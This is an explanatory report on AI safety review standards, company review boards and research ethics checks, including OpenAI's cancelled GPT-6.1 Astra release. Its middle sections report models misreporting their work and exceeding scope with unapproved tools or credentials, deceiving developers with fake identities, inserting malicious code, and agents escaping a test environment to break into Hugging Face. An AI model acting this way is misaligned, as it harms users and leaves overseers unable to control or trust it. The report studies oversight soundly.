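# Shared standards for AI safety review and the role of the Partnership on AI

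## What safety review is and what a common standard must settle

An AI safety review is a structured decision, backed by recorded evidence, on whether an AI system or project is safe enough to build, use or release. Companies do most of these reviews, on their own models before launch. Universities review research projects, and outside auditors test some systems. Each follows its own rules, so two developers who both call a model "low risk" may have run different tests and mean different things by "low". Several groups have tried to write shared rules, including the Partnership on AI, a non-profit organisation that brings companies, civil society groups and academics together to write guidance. How much of the field one standard could cover depends on what a review consists of and which parts people would have to agree on.

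### The steps of a review

Alder, an invented company, has just trained a model that writes software and answers science questions. It wants to sell access to the model and must first decide whether that is safe. The steps of a full review are scope, evidence, test results, judgment, decision, record and later re-review. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) follows older industrial standards and calls the steps planning, identifying, analysing, evaluating and mitigating risk, but the sequence is much the same.

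Alder's reviewers begin by writing down whether they are judging the model alone or the model with a web browser and the power to run code. They record whether only vetted businesses or anyone with an email address will use it. They also list the harms they will look for, including misuse that Alder never intended (most organisations do not do this systematically, according to Ziosi and colleagues). Alder should set its criteria for acceptable risk at this stage, because a team with a finished product and a launch date can usually find reasons to call an awkward score acceptable. For example, it might decide not to release the model without extra safeguards if the model gives a science graduate real help towards making a known biological weapon. This is a capability threshold, a level of ability, set in advance, at which a company must add safeguards or stop.

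Reviewers next gather evidence from automated tests, sessions in which experts try to draw dangerous help out of the model (red-teaming), trials that compare people working with and without it, and incident reports from earlier models. They then need a standard to judge the results against. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which the developer of the Claude models published with its September release, shows that this can produce a mixed picture. The model scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, where Anthropic had marked any score above 0.80 as notable. In a test that called for DNA fragments that would evade screening at gene-synthesis companies, the model met every criterion for only one pathogen in ten, which was below even the "low concern" threshold. Two chemistry experts rated its help as comparable to that of a knowledgeable specialist, but a third gave it zero out of four.

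Reviewers have to use judgment because no formula turns results like these into a verdict. Anthropic's lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons concerns significant help to people with basic technical training. The company found it difficult to say with full confidence whether the model crossed that threshold, and applied the protections as though it had. The higher threshold concerns models that could substitute for scarce, world-leading specialists, and Anthropic judged that this model fell short of it. Another team could read the same pages and reach a different conclusion, particularly about the higher threshold, where the argument relies partly on reviewers' impressions of weak ideas and poor strategic judgment.

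Alder can decide to release the model, release it only to vetted customers, hold it back, or add safeguards and repeat the review. Anthropic released two versions of the same model, one for general use that blocks certain biology and cybersecurity tasks, and one with looser blocks for vetted users.

The record has to explain all this to someone who was not present. In many safety-critical industries it takes the form of a safety case, "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence", that a system is safe for a given use in a given setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) traces the formal practice to the British nuclear industry in 1965. A record can be long and technically careful and still fail to connect the evidence with the decision. Google DeepMind, for instance, produced a safety case on whether its models could scheme, meaning pursue hidden aims against their overseers.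 In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), outside reviewers read it alongside the company's safety policy and its published description of the Gemini 2.5 Pro model. They could not tell whether the company had used the safety case in deciding to release the model or had meant it as research.

Reviews also go out of date. If Alder gives its model a web browser three months after launch, the original scope no longer covers the product. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI addresses this in its section on the most capable models, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces on its *Safety & Security Chapter* page. Companies that sign the code agree to update their assessment when further training or new tools materially change what a model can do, after serious incidents, and when better test methods cast doubt on the old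 results. If the company makes the change, it must finish the new assessment before putting the changed model on the market. New information can also change an earlier conclusion. In 2026 Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misaligned model behaviour from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents in its cybersecurity evaluations.

### Four kinds of rule, and who does the reviewing

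Suppose specialists agree that someone outside the company should test every new model for biological risk. That idea can take four forms. It can be a best practice, which practitioners recommend but nobody has to follow. It can be a technical standard, which is a specification that a recognised body, such as the International Organization for Standardization, has agreed through its formal process. It can be a voluntary commitment, which a company makes in public but no law obliges it to keep. Or it can be a law, which the company must follow and a regulator can punish it for breaking.

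In practice, these forms overlap. Signing the European code is voluntary, but it gives developers a way to meet duties that the EU's AI Act imposes on them whether or not they sign. The word "standard" also has a looser meaning in everyday use than it does in standards bodies. In *Standards, Incentives, and Evidence*, the policy researcher Miles Brundage uses it for a detailed and mutually agreed account of what counts as "safe and secure enough". Brundage points out that a field could have such an account without any technical standards, and that it could also have technical standards that are paywalled and that few people read. In his view, even a good standard does little alone, because developers need incentives to follow it and everyone else needs evidence that they do.

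The evidence depends heavily on who conducts the review. In an internal review, the company's staff run the tests and reach the verdict, while in a third-party assessment, outsiders test or check the model or the company itself. Most reviews today are largely internal with some outside input. For example, Anthropic ran most of its September evaluations in-house and used external testers' findings to inform its risk ratings and launch decision.

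An "external" review may also be less independent than the label suggests. Ziosi and colleagues cite research on early AI audits in which the developer chose and paid the assessor, defined the scope, and in some cases could veto publication of bad results. Access matters as much as independence. An outside assessor may be able to use only the ordinary product, or may see training data and internal documents. Tests of a model's outputs alone tend to miss risks. A standard that called only for "external testing" would leave nearly all of these conditions unspecified.

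### The ethics board as a model

The usual example of a review system that already works across thousands of separate institutions is the institutional review board, the committee that vets research on human beings at hospitals and universities. Five questions help explain how such a system works, and they apply equally well to any AI scheme: who wrote the rules, whom they bind, what they require of a review, who checks compliance, and what happens after a breach.

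American boards follow rules written by the federal government, whose departments apply one text, known as the Common Rule, to the research they conduct or support. AmeriCorps, the national service agency, stated in the Federal Register (2024) that it would support a non-exempt study only at an institution that had given an assurance of compliance and, where the rule requires board approval, had certified that approval. The rule therefore binds those who take federal money, and a company that pays for its own research can often stay outside it.

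The rule, as hosted by the University of Virginia (2023), requires a review board to have at least five members. One must have mainly non-scientific concerns, and one must have no tie to the institution. A member with a conflicting interest may supply information but may not otherwise take part. The board can approve a study, require changes or reject it, and approval at a full meeting takes a majority of the members present. Senior officials may block a study the board has approved, but they may not approve a study without the board's approval. Studies that need full-board review return to the board at least once a year, with some exceptions. Researchers must get approval before changing a study unless the change removes an immediate hazard to a subject.

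The board often belongs to the institution whose research it judges, so the review is internal even though one member comes from outside. The government oversees the process through records. The minutes must show how many members voted for, voted against and abstained, and institutions must keep the records for at least three years and let federal officials inspect them. After a breach, the board can suspend or end its approval. Serious or continuing non-compliance is reported to the funding department, which can then restrict the institution's assurance. The current rule, as listed in eCFR's *Basic HHS Policy for Protection of Human Research Subjects* (2026), also has a section on ending research support early.

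Research ethics boards follow common rules, so one board's approval means roughly what another's does, and institutions can rely on each other's reviews. When several American institutions run a study together, the rules generally require them to use a single board for the American part. AI developers could hardly accept each other's reviews while each picks its own tests and thresholds.

Other parts of the review-board model fit AI poorly. Researchers running a medical trial can identify their subjects, inform them and ask for their consent, but a developer releasing an AI model can't do this for everyone the model might harm. If a criminal uses Alder's model to write malware, the victims may never have heard of Alder. The Common Rule steers boards away from considering this kind of harm. It says that in weighing risks they should not consider the "possible long-range effects of applying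 knowledge gained in the research". A board following that instruction could approve a study of AI and pathogen design after checking that the volunteers were safe, without asking what the results might let other people do.

Approval also goes out of date sooner in AI. A study plan changes only when the researchers amend it, and they have to tell the board when they do. A model's abilities can change through further training, new tools, or a customer's use of it in a product that its developer never saw. A board can also suspend a trial, whereas a company that has published a model's parameters for anyone to download cannot recall the copies.

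### Agreeing on the process and agreeing on the risk

The Common Rule sets precise requirements for a review board's membership and minutes but leaves the central judgment to the board. The board must find the risks to subjects "reasonable in relation to anticipated benefits", but the rule gives no numerical threshold, so two boards can follow every clause and still disagree about the same study. The rule is mostly a process standard, which sets the steps of a review, who takes part and what records they keep, whereas a risk standard sets how much danger may remain at the end.

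Some industries have both, and Ziosi and colleagues give figures for two of them. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and a risk below one in a million is broadly acceptable.

AI guidance mostly describes a process for managing risk without setting how much risk is acceptable. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), a general guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which is now revising it, "does not prescribe risk tolerance". The European code goes further by requiring signatories to define and justify measurable tiers of risk, leave a safety margin, and proceed only if the model's risks are found acceptable.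 Each company still chooses what level of risk is acceptable. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, says the benefit is that companies must fix their criteria beforehand, so they cannot loosen them as a launch approaches.

That is a real gain, but it does not make two companies' verdicts equivalent. Suppose Alder and a rival, Birch, follow the same steps, and both their models score 0.81 on the same virology test. Alder has set its threshold at 0.80, so it holds its model back for more safeguards. Birch has set its threshold at 0.90, so it releases its model.

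They could reach different conclusions even with identical thresholds if Birch counted only marginal risk, the danger its model adds to some baseline. Developers use different baselines, including human performance, their own previous model and competitors' models. If each developer compares its model with a rival's latest release, every review can show little added risk while the total rises. Ziosi and colleagues discuss this as the "boiling frog" problem.

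Some companies have not specified how much risk they will accept. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores the policies in which developers say which dangerous abilities they test for and how they will respond. One developer scored 4 percent for setting a risk tolerance. It ruled out certain risks of "severe harm" without defining the phrase, and promised to bring risk to an "acceptable" level without saying what that level was. The paper recommends that developers state a maximum level of risk, ideally in probabilities and amounts of harm.

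Copying aviation's figure would not be enough, because reviewers would have no reliable way to tell whether a model met it. Historical data on the worst AI harms are sparse or absent, so developers use capability thresholds as a stand-in for risk. These thresholds describe what a model could help someone do, but they often leave out how many people are likely to try and what defences they would meet. They also suit harms such as discrimination poorly. Better measurement would reduce these problems, but somebody would still have to choose the limit. In American aviation, the Federal Aviation Administration chooses it, and a manufacturer cannot set a looser one for itself.

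## Review boards inside AI companies

Each AI company still decides how much risk to accept, so much depends on who inside the company makes that decision and whether anyone can overrule them. Many companies give part of the work to a review board, a group with a defined mandate to examine a project or system and advise on, approve or block it. These groups are called ethics boards, safety committees or responsibility councils, but their names don't reliably indicate their powers, which range from halting a launch to only writing to a chief executive who is free to ignore them.

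### Setting up a board

Suppose Alder, the invented developer from the previous section, wants a board before its next launch. The board could give general advice on strategy, as Microsoft's Aether (AI, Ethics and Effects in Engineering and Research) committee does. Advisers can influence choices that a launch review would come too late to change, such as whether to accept an investor who cares mainly about profit, but only if the directors listen. The board could instead review each model before release, which is a more decisive moment to step in but takes far more time and technical skill. Alder might also ask the board to interpret the company's ethical principles, which are usually too vague to settle a case on their own. That helps only if staff take the principles seriously; otherwise the board is mostly good for publicity. Most ambitiously, the board could choose some of Alder's directors,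 which would give it lasting influence over the company's leadership but no direct say over any one model.

Alder must then decide whether to put the board inside the company. A board of employees knows whom to ask and can see documents quickly. But senior managers can dismiss its members or close it, and employees may hesitate to argue against a profitable launch. Twitter fired several members of its Ethical AI team in 2022, which in effect shut the team down.

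An external board is a separate legal entity, usually tied to the company by contract. Meta's Oversight Board, which makes binding decisions about posts on Facebook and Instagram, is the most elaborate example. Meta funds a trust, the trust funds a company, and that company contracts the board's members. This structure gives the members some distance from Meta's managers. An external board could also serve several developers at once, building experience and spreading the cost, which no internal committee can do. But outsiders take longer to learn how a company works, the contract may stay secret, and few companies will give up that much control.

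Alder's directors could appoint the board's first members themselves or leave the task to a formation committee with time to vet candidates. If the company also picks every later member, it can gradually change the board's direction, so on many boards the members choose their own successors. Existing boards have between 5 and 22 members. A large board can take on more cases and bring in more kinds of expertise, but its members have more trouble agreeing. On a small board, a single conflict of interest has a greater effect.

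Time matters as much as expertise. The ethics board at Axon, an American company that makes Tasers and police body cameras, held two official meetings a year. Axon paid members $5,000 a year, plus $5,000 for each meeting they attended. That arrangement may be enough for broad advice, but hardly for reading several hundred pages of test results in the two weeks before a launch. Full-time members could do that reading, if Alder could find qualified people willing to leave their jobs.

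Voting rules can decide the outcome of a case. If the board needs a large majority to act, it will often fail to act. A deadlock then allows the launch if Alder may proceed unless the board objects, but blocks it if Alder needs the board's approval.

The board's power also depends on its legal basis. If Alder breaks a contractual promise to obey its board, it would typically owe compensation, but the board could not force it to withdraw the model. Rights under company law, such as those attached to a special class of shares, are typically enforceable. Members of a board with neither a contract nor such rights still have some leverage, because they can publish their advice or resign, and employees or shareholders may support them.

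Finally, the board needs money and information. A company that renews the board's budget every year can use the renewal to discourage awkward decisions. Meta reduced this problem by funding its trust several years ahead. Access to information is harder to protect because managers can withhold a bad result, send it late or bury it in a long document, perhaps without meaning to. Internal auditors and outside specialists can help the board check for this, although some of their work will duplicate tests the company has already commissioned.

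### Two boards that collapsed

Google announced its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council on 26 March 2019, to advise it on ethical questions about AI and other new technology. Its members, all from outside the company, included Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, and Dyan Gibbens, who ran a drone company. Google employees petitioned for James's removal, and one member, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, resigned publicly. Google closed the council on 4 April, before it had met.

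Google's council failed because of a dispute over its appointments, so its failure is not evidence of how Google would have treated its advice. A formation committee might have foreseen the dispute. But even with uncontroversial members, the council would have had no power to stop a Google product.

Axon's experience shows what an outside advisory board can and cannot do. In 2019 the board recommended that Axon keep face recognition off its body cameras, and the company agreed. In June 2022, shortly after the school shooting in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced that it would develop Taser-equipped drones for schools. It had not consulted the board about that plan, and a majority of the board had already advised against a more limited trial with police. Nine of the eleven members resigned, and Axon paused the project.

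Axon's board had no veto, so its influence depended on the company's willingness to take its advice. The company followed that advice in 2019 but bypassed the board three years later. The members' resignations then had more effect than their recommendation, but a board can use that tactic only once. The board's mandate also had a gap, because no rule required Axon to bring a new product to the board before announcing it.

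### The committees at the leading developers

OpenAI has two safety review bodies. The Safety Advisory Group is made up of senior staff who examine test results and safeguards and make a recommendation under the April 2025 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy on dangerous capabilities. The company's leadership, meaning the chief executive or a delegate, makes the final decision and can act without the group. The Safety and Security Committee oversees both the group and the leadership. OpenAI set it up in May 2024 with its chief executive, Sam Altman, as a member, and reorganised it that September under independent directors, with Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, as chair.

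When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, its agreement with Delaware's attorney general kept this committee under the non-profit foundation that controls the company. The agreement also confirmed that the committee can require safeguards, up to halting a release, even when the release meets the company's own risk thresholds.

Anthropic relies more on named individuals. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy of May 2025, the chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer" made the final decision on whether a model had crossed a capability threshold and whether its safeguards were good enough. Before going ahead, they had to share the decision and the evidence with the company's directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trust is an outside body with a special class of shares that lets it elect some of Anthropic's directors and, under its founding design, eventually a majority. The policy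 gave it no vote on a particular model. Because the trust exerts its influence by choosing directors, it can have a strong effect over several years but little in the week before a launch.

At Google DeepMind, the Responsibility and Safety Council recommends whether a project should continue and on what conditions, and the AGI Safety Council focuses on extreme risks from future systems that match or exceed people across most tasks. On paper, the company's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 also gives insiders the power to approve releases. Once a model reaches one of the framework's critical capability levels, Google may make it generally available only after a corporate governance body judges its safety case adequate, and the framework names these councils among the bodies that may review the company's response. It is hard to see from outside how insiders use this power. The external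 reviewers who read DeepMind's safety case on scheming could not tell whether the case had played any part in the release of Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Microsoft's Aether committee advises executives, who make the decisions. Under the company's Frontier Governance Framework of February 2025, staff send the officers in charge of AI governance a recommendation with the test results. Staff must argue in the recommendation that safeguards have reduced the risk to low or medium and that the benefits outweigh the remaining risk. The officers or their delegates then approve or reject it.

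The table applies the report's five questions to these boards. The last column covers only the consequences in each company's own rules, not those imposed by law.

| Board | Who wrote the rules | Whom they bind | What a review requires | Who checks | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's external council (2019) | Google | Nobody; advice only | Never settled in practice | Nobody | Nothing |
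| Axon's ethics board (to 2022) | Axon | Nobody; advice only | Discussion of products that Axon brought to it | The members | Members can object publicly or resign |
| OpenAI: Safety Advisory Group, and Safety and Security Committee | OpenAI; Delaware's terms for the committee | OpenAI | Reports on capabilities and safeguards, then a recommendation to leadership | The committee | The committee can halt a release |
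| Anthropic: chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer (2025 policy) | Anthropic | Anthropic | Reports on capabilities and safeguards, with internal comments | Directors and the trust, plus a periodic outside review of procedure | Staff can report it anonymously; no fixed penalty |
| Google DeepMind's two councils (2025 framework) | Google | Google's models | A safety case once a model reaches a critical level | The AGI Safety Council | No fixed penalty |
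| Microsoft's executive officers (2025 framework) | Microsoft | Microsoft | Test results and a case for deployment | Internal audit and directors | No fixed penalty |

In nearly every row, the company wrote the rules, can change them, and is the only company bound by them. OpenAI's committee is a partial exception because a state official's terms back its powers. The bodies also differ in what they assess. Google DeepMind's councils judge a safety case, Microsoft's officers weigh benefits against remaining risk, and Anthropic's two officials determined whether a threshold had been crossed.

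### The cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI gave the clearest public example so far of an internal review stopping a launch. It had planned to bring GPT-6.1 Astra to ChatGPT and to Codex, its coding product, in October. The model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without human help, but researchers raised safety concerns during internal testing. Zeff (2026) broke the story in the Wall Street Journal on 28 September, in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, and OpenAI confirmed the same day that it would not release the model.

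Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had regressed in two areas compared with its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. It did not always tell users truthfully what it had or had not done. It also did worse at what OpenAI calls "scope authorization", as it would proceed without asking permission and sometimes turned to outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

The two problems are worse together. For example, a programmer might ask the model to repair a broken website, but the model might lack the password to a database. If it uses a colleague's password that it finds in an old file, then reports that the repair went smoothly, the programmer will see a working website and won't know that anything needs checking.

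Jain described a trade-off behind the result. A model that stops at every obstacle is of little use, and OpenAI had been trying to train out this "laziness". CNN's *‘Didn’t quite meet the bar’* (2026) quotes Jain as saying that GPT-6.1 Astra had improved on laziness but fell short on staying within scope and on how it reported its work to users. Persistence could lead to overreach, since both involve carrying on past an obstacle.

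The model that followed GPT-6 Astra stayed off the market because of how it behaved, which is a different kind of standard from the capability thresholds in OpenAI's published framework. *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Axios, 2026) reports that Astra was the first model OpenAI rated "critical" for cybersecurity, the framework's most serious threshold, meaning it could potentially find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI slowed Astra's release to add safety testing, then launched it in September with its strongest cyber abilities reserved for a small group of trusted testers.

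OpenAI can limit who uses a model's hacking skills, but restrictions work less well against a tendency to exceed instructions, because that might appear in any task for any customer.

It is less clear who made the decision. *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety concerns* (CNN and Sunil, 2026) attributes it to OpenAI, with Jain as the company's spokesperson, and mentions neither the Safety Advisory Group nor the Safety and Security Committee. Under the 2025 framework, the formal decision would belong to the company's leadership unless the Safety and Security Committee stepped in. This evidence is not enough to credit either body with the refusal.

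The published explanation also gave little detail. Jain's quoted statements identify the two weak areas but include no scores or pass mark. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), by comparison, has sections on whether the earlier model respected warnings, whether it declined to exploit a planted weakness, and whether it deceived users about its coding. It also covers outside tests by the UK's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception. OpenAI's website presents its system cards as documents about deployed systems, and the company never launched GPT-6.1. A refusal to release a model can therefore leave less public evidence than a release, although other developers could learn a lot from the tests a model failed.

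Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, reports that OpenAI planned to continue the work by building later versions on the same base model while trying to correct the faults. OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which covers the next models it released, on 17 November, seven weeks after the cancellation. An outsider would need the scores for both GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2 to judge whether OpenAI kept to its September standard.

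### How much one refusal proves

The decision is good evidence that internal testing can stop a valuable product close to its launch date. It also had drawbacks for OpenAI, as the news broke on the eve of its annual developer conference and Jackson describes users promising to switch to Anthropic's models. A publicity stunt is a less likely explanation because, as Jackson points out, investors had begun to react badly to safety concerns. Jackson accepts, though, that calling a model too dangerous to sell, which makes it sound impressive, is the kind of talk that has helped the industry in the past.

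This case is much weaker evidence about boards. A veto matters when reviewers want to stop and executives want to continue, and no such disagreement has come to light here. If the safety team and the leadership both thought the model unfit, the outcome would have been the same with a powerful board, an advisory one or none. Outsiders also cannot count the cases in which reviewers objected and were overruled, because companies seldom announce them.

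Jain described GPT-6.1 as worse than its predecessor. That kind of comparison can stop a decline, but it doesn't establish that the earlier model was safe. On the day the cancellation became public, the UK's AI Security Institute released findings on GPT-6 Astra, which had passed a release review a few weeks earlier and was already on sale. Jackson reports that in simulations, the model carried out unsanctioned attacks at a higher rate than previous OpenAI models. It created fake identities to deceive developers and slipped malicious code into open-source projects. The model often seemed to detect that it was in a simulation, which makes the result harder to interpret, but the institute's Robert Kirk still found it concerning because the model also attacked targets it had described as real.

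A review at release can also come too late. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, an incident that did not depend on any sale to a customer. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was pausing parts of its work on Astra. In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI describes stricter isolation, monitoring of the models' full activity, and an alignment evaluation that can block a model before staff use it. This evaluation moves part of the review to a stage before internal use, where most of the boards described above have no explicit role.

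### Whether a board needs a veto or outside members

A veto determines whether a company must obey its review board, and outside membership affects whether the board will tell the company something it does not want to hear. Critics often conflate these two features when they say that a board without a veto or outside members is only advisory.

The critics are right about the veto almost by definition, since a board that cannot block a decision can only advise on it. Advice can still influence a company, as Axon's reversal on face recognition showed, but the company decides each time whether to follow it. Appointing outside members does not give a board a veto. Google's council consisted entirely of outsiders and had no power, while Google DeepMind's internal councils can, on paper, withhold an approval that a release requires. But employees may be unwilling to withhold it when a launch matters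 to the people who set their pay. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has both outside members and the power to block a release, so it comes closest to meeting the critics' objection, though its members are still directors of the organisation whose work they review.

One reasonable argument for keeping reviews inside companies is speed. Models change until shortly before launch, incidents need a response within hours, and a board that meets twice a year cannot keep up. This is a good reason to let staff stop something quickly, but a much weaker reason to let executives approve something quickly, because a two-week delay costs money but seldom makes a model more dangerous. A company could allow any senior reviewer to pause a model immediately and still require the full board's agreement before release.

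Confidentiality is also a fair concern, since test results can reveal how to misuse a model and launch plans are valuable to rivals. But outside directors of large companies already handle commercial secrets under legal duties and confidentiality agreements. The concern is a better reason to select outsiders carefully, and perhaps to give them a secure place to read the most sensitive results, than to exclude them.

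The companies' strongest argument is expertise. The people who best understand a new model's faults are usually those who trained and tested it, and OpenAI's own researchers raised the alarm about GPT-6.1. An outside member with a few hours a month would probably have missed the problem or learned of it from them. But finding a fault is a separate task from deciding whether to accept it, so outsiders could leave the testing to staff and vote on the result, provided staff can report problems to them without going through the managers who want to launch.

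Some critics would take the decision away from the company. Kate Devlin, a professor of AI and society at King's College London quoted by Sunil, took the cancellation as a reminder that technology companies, not regulators, still decide what is safe. Jackson thinks OpenAI probably made the right decision but calls it "negligent and naive" to rely on any private company to keep doing so, since a competitor may see another firm's caution as a chance to get ahead. A better board at OpenAI would not stop a competitor from acting on that chance.

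Companies could adopt a shared rule about review boards without agreeing on how much risk is acceptable. A suitable model would be the rule that bars officials from approving a study that the institutional review board has not approved. OpenAI's 2025 framework instead lets the company's leadership overrule objections from its Safety Advisory Group, and relies on a committee of directors to catch bad decisions afterwards.

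## Review boards and ethics checks for AI research

Most company review boards see a model late, when it is nearly finished and a launch is planned. A research project is easier to change while it is still a proposal, or at least before publication. Institutional review boards seldom review AI research at these stages, because most of it studies algorithms and has no human subjects to protect. Stanford University tried to fill this gap by making ethics review a condition of grant money, and NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, by questioning authors who submit papers. The Partnership on AI asked researchers, their managers and publishers to run similar checks voluntarily.

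### Stanford's condition on grants

Stanford's Ethics and Society Review, which began in 2020, relies on a funder to enforce it. The university's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI) agreed to withhold grants until applicants had completed the review. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021), who designed and ran the scheme, describe its first year in *ESR*. They chose grants because a university has few other opportunities to influence AI researchers, who can often work without ethics approval but are usually seeking funding.

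Applicants attach a short statement to their proposal, about a page for a small grant. They describe the risks to society, particular groups and people in other countries. They also give a principle for reducing each risk and say how their design follows it. The panel added this last part because early applicants tended to name a risk and then argue that it was unlikely. The panel tells applicants in its instructions, *Ethics and Society Review (ESR) Statement*, to consider what happens once the research leaves the laboratory and someone else sells it. The institutional review board remains responsible for reviewing risks to people taking part in the study.

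HAI judges scientific merit first and sends only the proposals it wants to fund to the ethics panel. At least two academics read each proposal, one from a related field and one with a different perspective, such as a philosopher or an anthropologist. They write comments and rate their level of concern from 1 to 5. The chairs use these scores, which applicants never see, to choose the difficult cases to discuss at a meeting. The panel then either recommends releasing the money or asks the applicants to respond, sometimes over several rounds. It can recommend against funding, but HAI's leadership makes the final decision if the panel and the applicants cannot agree.

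One team wanted to build sensors that detect stress at work. The team acknowledged in its statement that oppressive employers might use them for surveillance, but promised only to take privacy seriously. The panel asked for specific design features. The team replied with a plan to protect its data, but still did not address what would happen after the technology went on sale. The panel accepted the team's eventual promise to explain the privacy features, and why they mattered, in every paper from the project. This safeguard is modest because an employer who buys a similar sensor does not have to read the papers.

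The panel reviewed 41 proposals in its first year, six for large grants and 35 for small "seed" grants. It sent back all six large proposals and ten of the small ones (29 percent), and eventually supported every project. Panellists raised risks that the applicants had not mentioned in 26 of the 35 seed proposals.

Bernstein and colleagues then surveyed the seed-grant researchers, and people from 23 of the 35 projects replied. Of these, 58 percent said the review had influenced their project's design, and all were willing to go through it again. But in interviews, only four of the 16 interviewees could name a concrete change they had made, although one of them had changed the project's main research question. Six expected the review to shape their work later, and five saw no effect on their design. The remaining interviewee said the advice might have helped if the team had not already collected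 its data.

These figures are based on researchers' self-reports, collected soon after they won money from the institute that required the review. The study had no comparison group and no record of what the researchers thought beforehand. Some had applied because they liked the idea of an ethics review, and nobody from a third of the projects answered the survey. Using interviewers from outside the panel may have made it easier for researchers to complain, but nobody checked whether researchers kept their promises in the finished projects. The results are decent evidence that researchers will put up with such a review and that a panel notices risks they miss, but they provide little evidence about whether the resulting technology was any safer.

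By November 2024, the scheme had covered more than 160 proposals and $67 million in funding, according to Stanford HAI (2024). Bias came up in 80 percent of HAI projects and deliberate misuse in 61 percent. In one case, researchers planned an algorithm to predict whether new chemicals would be toxic. Examples in the statement's instructions led them to see that someone could use it to find poisons. They offered to monitor its use, but the panel pressed for more, so they consulted federal policymakers and industry. They found the existing guidance inadequate and went back to the panel, which began writing a framework to address the misuse of AI in biomedicine.

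In its *2026 Seed Grants* call, for about 25 grants of up to $75,000, HAI still required the statement and listed the panel's recommendations among its selection criteria. Follow-up looks weaker than planned. Bernstein and colleagues intended to revisit projects through annual grant reports, but in the 2026 call HAI asks for a final report on findings, impact and publications and doesn't mention the promises made to the panel.

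The review applies only to researchers seeking this particular funding. Bernstein and colleagues answer the objection that it threatens academic freedom by noting that researchers who dislike the panel's demands can find another funder. However, researchers with dangerous projects can also avoid the review this way. A review required by a national funder would be harder to avoid, and American law has moved in that direction. A 2022 statute, summarised in PolicyRisk's *§19052 Research Ethics*, gave the National Science Foundation two years to account for ethical, social, safety and security risks in its funding rules. Three months after that deadline, the Stanford group was still answering the foundation's request for ideas. It suggested that applicants, who already describe how their work could benefit society, should also describe how it could do harm.

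### NeurIPS and the limits of a flag

A paper at NeurIPS, the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems, can help a researcher win a job or a grant, which gives the organisers some leverage. In 2020 they required every paper to include a "broader impact" section on its possible good and bad effects on society. Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021), in *AI Ethics Statements*, collected the sections from all 1,898 accepted papers. The average length was 169 words, and the longest section, in OpenAI's paper on its GPT-3 language model, was 4,337 words. About 10 percent of papers opted out, some with just "Not applicable", which the organisers allowed for very theoretical work.

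In their compulsory statements for NeurIPS, authors used words meaning "positive" an average of 4.6 times and words meaning "negative" 3.6 times. Word counts are a crude measure, but the difference is unsurprising, since authors hoping for acceptance have little reason to dwell on the harm their work might do. In 2021, after authors asked for more guidance and flexibility, NeurIPS replaced the compulsory section with a checklist that included a question about whether authors had discussed negative effects.

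NeurIPS also started a separate ethics review in 2020. Its chairs, quoted on the blog Computational Complexity (2021), recruited 22 ethics reviewers, who assessed 13 papers that ordinary reviewers had flagged but rated highly on technical grounds. VentureBeat reported that the conference rejected four papers on ethical grounds that year. NeurIPS counted 474 flagged papers in 2022 (4.37 percent of submissions) and 502 in 2023 (3.77 percent). A flag only refers a paper for ethics review, and reviewers confirmed ethical problems in 31 of the 81 flagged papers in the 2022 datasets and benchmarks track.

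NeurIPS adopted a Code of Ethics in 2023, and its checklist now asks whether the research conforms to the code "in every respect". The justification for an answer can be very short. *ARA* (2026), a paper on automated checks of scientific results, states only that its authors "reviewed and followed" the code in its completed checklist. The checklist also asks whether a paper discusses both positive and negative effects on society, and an author can truthfully answer yes after a superficial discussion.

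Under NeurIPS's (2026) rules for this year's conference, ethics reviewers advise the main programme committee, which makes the decisions. Each reviewer reads up to five papers and suggests ways to reduce harm. The committee may reject a paper for a gross violation of the code, but the organisers say this is rare and that the process is not meant as punishment. They do not publicly label flagged papers, and authors choose whether to publish the ethics reviews of accepted papers, so outsiders can't easily find out which warnings authors ignored. The workload has also grown, with submissions rising from 9,467 in 2020 to 21,575 in 2025, according to NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025).

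The best evidence on what flags achieve comes from another large conference, the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), which publishes reviews of both rejected and accepted papers. In *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026) found 107 flagged submissions there in 2022 and 1,100 in 2026. For 446 flagged papers that were rejected or withdrawn, they found a version that later appeared elsewhere and compared it with the ICLR submission.

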